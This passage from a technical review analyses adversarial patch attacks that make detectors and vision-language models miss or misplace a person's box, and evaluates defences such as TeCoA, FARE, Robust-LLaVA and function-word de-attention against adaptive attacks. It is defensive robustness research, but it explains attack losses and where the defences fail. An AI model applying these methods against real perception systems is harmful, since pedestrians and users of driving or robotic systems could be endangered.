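$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{\text{number of photographs in } G \text{ where the model fails with the adversarial patch}}{|G|}$$

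where $G$ is the set of photographs in which the model succeeds with the gray square. Suppose a model finds the person in 80 of 100 photographs with the gray square. With the adversarial patch, it fails on 20 of those 80 and on all of the other 20. The ordinary failure rate is 40%, but the conditional rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

The study also divides the failures into three kinds. In an omission, the model returns no usable box. In a substitution, it draws a box around the patch. In a displacement, it draws a box that fits neither the person nor the patch. A box that exactly fits the patch always fails, because the patch covers at most a quarter of the person's box, so its IoU with that box is at most 0.25.

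The table shows the results as percentages of $G$. Rounding explains the small differences between the totals and the sums of their parts.

| Model | How it produces a box | Failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectors** | | | | | |
| YOLO11s | confidence score | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO26s | confidence score | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| RT-DETRv2 | confidence score | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
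| GDINO-Tiny | match with text | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| GDINO-Base | match with text | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| YOLO-World | match with text | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| **Vision-language models** | | | | | |
| InternVL3-2B | opening token | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | opening token | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | free text | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | free text | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
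| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | free text | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

The range for vision-language models, 9.2% to 57.7%, overlaps with the range for detectors, 18.2% to 78.3%. Replacing a detector with a vision-language model could therefore make a system more or less vulnerable, depending on the two models.

A model's output format is a good predictor of how it fails. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin a box with a special token. The attack makes that token less likely, and without it the model returns no box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they can locate the person, so nearly all their failures are boxes in the wrong place.

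### Why a misplaced box is harder to notice

A program that receives no box can query the model again, slow the vehicle down or switch to another sensor. A misplaced box is harder to catch because it has the same format as a correct one. Detectors return a confidence score with each box, which a program can check, but a vision-language model usually returns only the coordinates. The program then has to compare the box with something else, such as the previous video frame or another model's output.

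Liang and colleagues consider a box on the patch arguably the worst failure, because it directs the system to an object the attacker is carrying. The box is also too small. If a person's box should be 300 pixels high and 100 wide, the patch is 50 pixels high, and a program that estimates distance from box height would place the person at six times their true distance.

The study goes too far in treating a missing box as a visible failure, since that depends on the request. A user who asks a robot to pick up the red cup knows there is a cup, so a reply without a box is clearly a failure. But when a model checks for pedestrians ahead of a car, a missing box is also the correct result for an empty street, so an omission may be as hard to notice as a misplaced box and at least as dangerous.

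### Street images

The way a model fails can change with the set of images. Liang and colleagues tested the same patches on 999 street photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, which they had not used for training. InternVL3's overall failure rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%. Its rate of missing boxes fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, while its rate of misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. PaliGemma 2's failure rate fell to 15.4%, and just over half of its failures were still missing boxes. Qwen3-VL's failure rate nearly doubled to 39.7%, the highest of the five vision-language models, and almost all of its failures were still misplaced boxes.

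InternVL3's result is less reliable than the others. It located only 27.6% of the people without a patch, or about 276 of 999, but 305 with the gray square. In at least 29 of those 305 photographs, then, it couldn't find the person without a patch. The square may have helped by marking the person's position, so some of the model's failures may reflect the loss of that help rather than a successful attack. A patch with a random pattern would be a useful second control, because the gray square accounts for the covered area but not for the effect of a busy texture.

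The two GDINO detectors changed similarly. For GDINO-Base, missing boxes fell from 29.9% to 1.4%, while boxes on the patch rose from 10.7% to 18.0%. The three detectors with fixed categories still failed mostly by returning no box.

### How reliable is the ranking?

The three models that write boxes as free text have the lowest failure rates of the vision-language models, but this may be because the attack is poorly suited to them. The researchers optimized patches with a different loss for each of three types of model. For detectors with fixed categories, the loss lowers the highest confidence score for a person. For open-vocabulary detectors, it lowers the strongest match with the word "person". For vision-language models, it lowers the log-probability of the token that opens a box.

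This loss works well when a single token determines whether the model outputs a box. It is much less direct when the model will write coordinates anyway, because the attack succeeds only if those coordinates move far enough. In the experiments on screen clicks, a loss based on the distance between coordinates made far more correct clicks miss than an ordinary token loss did. A similar loss might produce patches that work much better on Qwen3-VL, LFM2.5-VL and MiniCPM-V, but Liang and colleagues didn't test one.

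Their additional experiments show how much the ranking depends on the test settings. In each row below, the researchers kept the same patch and changed one setting.

| Model | Setting changed | Failures in the main test | Range of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | wording of the prompt | 9.2% | 9.2–42.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | wording of the prompt | 57.7% | 28.0–57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | IoU threshold, 0.5 to 0.9 | 20.1% | 20.1–95.6% |
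| PaliGemma 2-3B | IoU threshold, 0.5 to 0.9 | 55.2% | 55.2–68.6% |
| GDINO-Base | confidence threshold, 0.1 to 0.4 | 54.9% | 3.6–77.4% |
| YOLO11s | confidence threshold, 0.1 to 0.7 | 78.3% | 67.2–83.8% |

The patch for MiniCPM-V, which looks like the most robust of the eleven models in the main test, caused more than four times as many failures when the prompt began "Identify the person" instead of "Locate the person" and omitted the instruction to output nothing else. With that wording, MiniCPM-V failed more often than InternVL3 did with two of its four prompts. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers repeated the gray-square test for each wording. If they didn't, part of this increase may come from the prompt itself. LFM2.5-VL's failure rate instead fell from 14.3% with the prompt used in training to between 1.3% and 2.3% with the others.

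The IoU threshold matters most for models that always return a box. At a threshold of 0.9, a box fails if it moves sideways by just over 5% of its width. Qwen3-VL's 95.6% rate therefore means that its boxes were usually somewhat inaccurate, not that they missed the person. A system that only needs a person's rough location could tolerate most of these errors, but a robot arm reaching for a small object might not.

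The detectors' ranking depends on how confident they must be before they report a box. At a threshold of 0.1, GDINO-Base failed on only 3.6% of photographs, lower than any vision-language model's rate in the main test. A detector with a low threshold reports more boxes, and the study counts it as successful if any of them fits the person. The failure rate doesn't include the false alarms that a low threshold is likely to cause. A fair comparison with vision-language models would require setting each detector's threshold so that it produces about as many false alarms as they do.

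The study also doesn't show how well the patches would work on real clothing. The researchers rotated the patches and varied their brightness during training, and restricted them to printable colours, but they added every patch to the photographs digitally. Folds in a shirt, distance and the camera's processing could weaken the effect, perhaps more for some models than for others.

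## Do defences protect captions and boxes as well as short answers?

The most common defence is a vision encoder trained on attacked images, and it protects captions at least as well as short answers. Much less is known about boxes, because the main papers on robust encoders for models such as LLaVA don't test them.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the encoder while it learns. For each batch of photographs, the researchers run projected gradient descent against the encoder in its current state, then adjust its weights so that it handles the altered photographs better. The next batch needs fresh perturbations, because the encoder has changed. With $\theta$ for the encoder's weights, the whole procedure is

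$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is an ordinary untargeted attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Methods differ mainly in the loss $L$.

TeCoA trains against class labels. It uses ImageNet photographs and turns each category into a sentence $t_k$, such as "A photo of a coffee mug". CLIP's text encoder $g$ converts the sentences into vectors, and the loss rewards an altered photograph for lying closer to its own category's sentence than to the others:

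$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_k))}}$$

The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits the TeCoA paper with the observation that standard adversarial training breaks CLIP's match between images and text. TeCoA's loss is meant to preserve that match, but does so only for the listed categories. If a photograph labelled "mug" shows a red mug beside a newspaper, the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information about the colour or the newspaper.

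*Robust CLIP* points out a second problem. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so training can change the length of the encoder's vectors without penalty. LLaVA's projection layer uses that length and was trained on vectors of the original size.

FARE, the method that *Robust CLIP* introduces, needs no labels or text. It pulls the vector of the altered photograph towards the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one:

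$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The embedding attack on MiniGPT-v2 maximizes almost the same distance, so FARE trains the encoder against that kind of attack. A perturbation of zero is also within the budget, so a low loss keeps the vectors of clean photographs close to their original values. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. The fine-tuning takes two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

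Later methods often combine the two ideas. PMG-AFT, for example, keeps a classification objective and also matches the original model's predictions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder's responses to limit how far the image vectors drift.

### Does training on labels help with captions?

The original TeCoA used only two attack steps at ε = 1/255, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). For a fairer comparison, *Robust CLIP* trained both methods with ten steps at ε = 4/255. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on clean images and under a strong white-box attack at the same budget.

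| Test | Original CLIP, clean / attacked | TeCoA, clean / attacked | FARE, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 / 3.1 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 102.4 / 40.9 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 / 1.0 | 48.6 / 19.5 | 61.6 / 22.8 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 74.5 / 0.0 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 68.3 / 30.5 |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 37.1 / 0.0 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 27.6 / 10.9 |

The protection gained by training on a closed list of labels carries over to open-ended outputs. TeCoA, which was trained without captions, raised the COCO captioning score under attack from 3.1 to 35.3. On VQAv2 under attack, TeCoA and FARE differ by 1.2 points, which is within sampling error for 500 images. FARE does somewhat better than TeCoA on captioning under attack.

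The drawback of using labels is clearer on clean images. TeCoA lost 24% of the COCO caption score and 15% of VQAv2 accuracy, while FARE lost 11% and 8%. Both lost most on TextVQA, 44% for TeCoA and 26% for FARE. The drop in reading ability isn't surprising, because naming the main object in a photograph doesn't require reading a sign in the background.

These encoders are much better at preventing an attacker from forcing a chosen caption than at keeping the caption correct. *Robust CLIP* ran targeted attacks of 10,000 steps at ε = 4/255, using 25 images for each of six target strings. LLaVA produced the attacker's string every time with its original encoder, but never with either encoder trained at that ε. Under the untargeted attack, FARE's caption score still fell by 60%.

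### Larger robust encoders

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue that two passes over ImageNet are too few. They use encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on billions of web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The larger one has a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for LLaVA's usual encoder. Because the replacement encoder's vectors differ from CLIP's, they also train LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with it.

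The paper reports average gains of twofold for captions and 1.5-fold for answers. This compares scores on two different scales, one of which includes more lucky guesses. The next table instead divides every score by what LLaVA with the original CLIP achieved on clean images, so the loss from the defence and the loss from the attack are in the same unit. All attacks use ε = 4/255.

| Test | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | Robust-LLaVA, clean | Robust-LLaVA, attacked |
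|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 93% | 28% | 87% | 61% |
| Flickr30k captions | 79% | 22% | 76% | 45% |
| VQAv2 | 88% | 38% | 90% | 65% |
| TextVQA | 76% | 22% | 55% | 33% |

Under attack, the larger encoder adds 33 percentage points on COCO, 24 on Flickr30k and 27 on VQAv2, so captions and ordinary short answers gain similar amounts. TextVQA gains only 11 points, and even without an attack, Robust-LLaVA scores barely half as high on it as the original.

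Guessing still inflates the VQAv2 scores. In a weaker attack from the paper's appendix, the undefended LLaVA scored 34.7, 34.8 and 33.8 on VQAv2 at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Because the score barely changed as the budget quadrupled, it probably consists largely of guesses, so 34 is a reasonable estimate of the blind baseline, the score without the image. With 34 subtracted from the VQAv2 scores and 3 from the caption scores, Robust-LLaVA kept about 60% of what the image adds on COCO captions and 37% of what it adds on VQAv2. FARE kept 26% on captions. Its VQAv2 score under the main attack was 28.9, below the assumed blind baseline, so it might have done better without the image.

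By this estimate, the defences protect captioning better than question answering. The estimate is rough because the attack on VQAv2 uses the reference answers, so it also suppresses correct guesses.

The comparison with FARE also doesn't show which change helped, because Robust-LLaVA has a larger encoder, more training data and a language model adapted to that encoder. Adapting the language model doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA around a smaller robust encoder that had learned only from ImageNet. Under the weaker attack at 4/255, that model scored 53.5 on COCO captions, compared with 61.1 for FARE and 93.2 for the model with the billion-parameter encoder.

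The weak TextVQA score may have more to do with training the encoder on class labels than with adversarial training. LLaVA scored 106.5 on clean COCO captions but only 11.2 on TextVQA when its encoder was an ImageNet classifier trained without adversarial attacks. Such an encoder can apparently support good captions of everyday scenes while being nearly useless for reading text in images.

Giving LLaVA both encoders does not solve the problem. Adding the original CLIP to the billion-parameter encoder raised clean TextVQA accuracy from 24.3 to 46.2, but the caption score under the weaker attack dropped from 93.2 to 18.1 because the attacker can target the original CLIP.

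Tests on clean photographs also understate how much the defence worsens captions in use. Between the mildest and the thickest simulated fog, LLaVA's caption score fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 57% with Robust-LLaVA and 84% with FARE. For a driver-assistance system, fog might be a more common problem than attacks.

### Subtracting the function words

Tian and colleagues' method, function-word de-attention, defends a different part of the model. It works on the separate network that combines image and text in models such as ALBEF. In this network, cross-attention passes information from the image patches to each word. Tian and colleagues suspect that function words such as "the" and "of" make attacks easier, because these words carry little meaning and appear in almost every sentence.

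The defended model computes cross-attention twice, once for the whole phrase and once with everything except the function words masked. It then subtracts the second result from the first:

$$\hat A=\min\big(A-\mathcal G(A_{\text{patch}}),\;A-\mathcal G(A_{\text{word}})\big)$$

$A$ is the output for the whole phrase. $A_{\text{patch}}$ and $A_{\text{word}}$ are the function-word outputs normalized across image patches and across words, respectively, and the gate $\mathcal G$ controls how much to subtract. The main version applies the subtraction in the first two layers and half of the attention heads. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual with the subtraction in place and uses no attacked images.

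The list of 91 function words includes "on", "under", "above" and "not". In "the cup under the shelf", "under" may be the word that identifies the cup. The paper tests grounding only on RefCOCO+, whose rules barred location words from its phrases, so steady clean accuracy there is weak evidence that the defence handles phrases like this one.

### An attack that knows about the defence

JPEG compression and blur stopped most click attacks, but they have not been tested against adaptive attacks, which are redesigned with knowledge of the defence. For an adversarially trained encoder, the first step in such a test is to attack the defended model itself. In *Robust CLIP*, adversarial COCO images made for the undefended LLaVA had little effect on LLaVA with FARE, whose CIDEr stayed at 105.3, but images made for the defended model cut it to 40.9. Images made against FARE also damage the original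 model's captions.

Tian and colleagues gave their attacks full access to the defended model and added one adaptive attack, which masks the function words in the text it optimizes against. In retrieval, a targeted attack succeeds if the altered image ranks first, or among the first five, for a caption that doesn't belong to it. The paper averages the two rates. These are the results on Flickr30k at ε = 4/255, in percent:

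| Model | Ordinary attack, undefended / defended | Masked attack, undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 16.1 / 13.7 | 80.9 / 75.8 |
| TCL | 81.1 / 58.6 | 81.6 / 86.2 |
| BLIP | 86.4 / 28.4 | 71.3 / 60.6 |

If an attacker uses whichever attack works better, the defence lowers the success rate by 26 points on BLIP and by 5 on ALBEF, but raises it by almost 5 on TCL. The paper's summary figures, such as an average relative reduction of 56% for BLIP at this budget, look stronger because they average over three attacks, including ones that no informed attacker would choose.

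In the ALBEF row, masking function words raised the attack success rate on the undefended model from 16% to 81%. This also fits poorly with the theory behind the method. If function words made the model vulnerable, masking them should not help an attacker.

Masking words is also a fairly mild adaptation. The defence takes the minimum of two branches, so gradients pass through only one at a time. An attacker could replace the minimum with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but the paper doesn't test this.

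### Boxes from ALBEF

For grounding, a targeted attack succeeds if the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's box. The reported success rates subtract the rate of such matches on clean images, which was 10.4% in one test split and 20.9% in the other.

Few targeted attacks succeeded without the function-word defence, so the defence's relative reduction of over 90% in their success rate is weak evidence that it protects the model. The masked attack did no better than the others. Doubling the pixel budget also hardly increased success on the undefended model, which suggests that the attacks were poor at moving ALBEF's boxes.

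The untargeted results, which measure how far accuracy falls, are more informative. In these tests, the paper reports the function-word method only in combination with TeCoA or FARE. ALBEF was adversarially fine-tuned for one pass, at a small budget chosen to preserve clean accuracy. The table shows RefCOCO+ accuracy under projected gradient descent at ε = 4/255.

| Defence | First split, clean / attacked | Second split, clean / attacked |
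|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 / 44.5 | 46.3 / 31.4 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 / 56.4 | 45.0 / 42.1 |
| TeCoA and function words | 64.9 / 57.0 | 45.3 / 41.9 |

TeCoA saved roughly 11 points on each split while losing little more than one, and subtracting function words added almost nothing. So adversarial training can protect boxes in a model that picks them from a list of proposals. In untargeted retrieval on ALBEF, by contrast, TeCoA reduced the average attack success rate by a relative margin of less than 1%.

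A stronger attack might shrink this advantage for boxes. At ε = 2/255, projected gradient descent removed 27% of the undefended model's accuracy in these tests, while the earlier attack on ALBEF's match score removed 38% on the validation split. Tian and colleagues didn't run that attack on the defended models.

### Boxes and clicks in current models

None of these three papers tests a robust encoder on boxes or clicks that a model writes as text. *Robust CLIP* leaves perception tasks to later work, Malik and colleagues test captions and answers, and Tian and colleagues say they haven't applied their method to models such as LLaVA and Qwen.

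The protection may not carry over fully to boxes, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. TeCoA and FARE both apply their loss to a single vector that summarizes the image. A photograph with a cup on the left and one with the cup on the right can have very similar summaries, and the same caption fits both. A box depends on where the cup appears among the patch tokens, and neither loss directly penalizes an attack that shifts this evidence. A shift of three 14-pixel patches would make a 100-pixel box fail the usual IoU test, while the caption "a red cup on a table" would still be true.

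LLaVA reads only the patch tokens, yet FARE, which trains on the summary vector, clearly improves its captions under attack. That training must therefore make the patch tokens somewhat more stable. It is unclear whether they become stable enough to keep a box from shifting by more than a third of its width.

Researchers could easily test whether FARE protects boxes by putting its encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and measuring accuracy on RefCOCO under an attack whose loss uses the distance between coordinates. If the boxes were poorly protected, a natural next step would be to apply FARE's loss to every patch token as well as to the summary.
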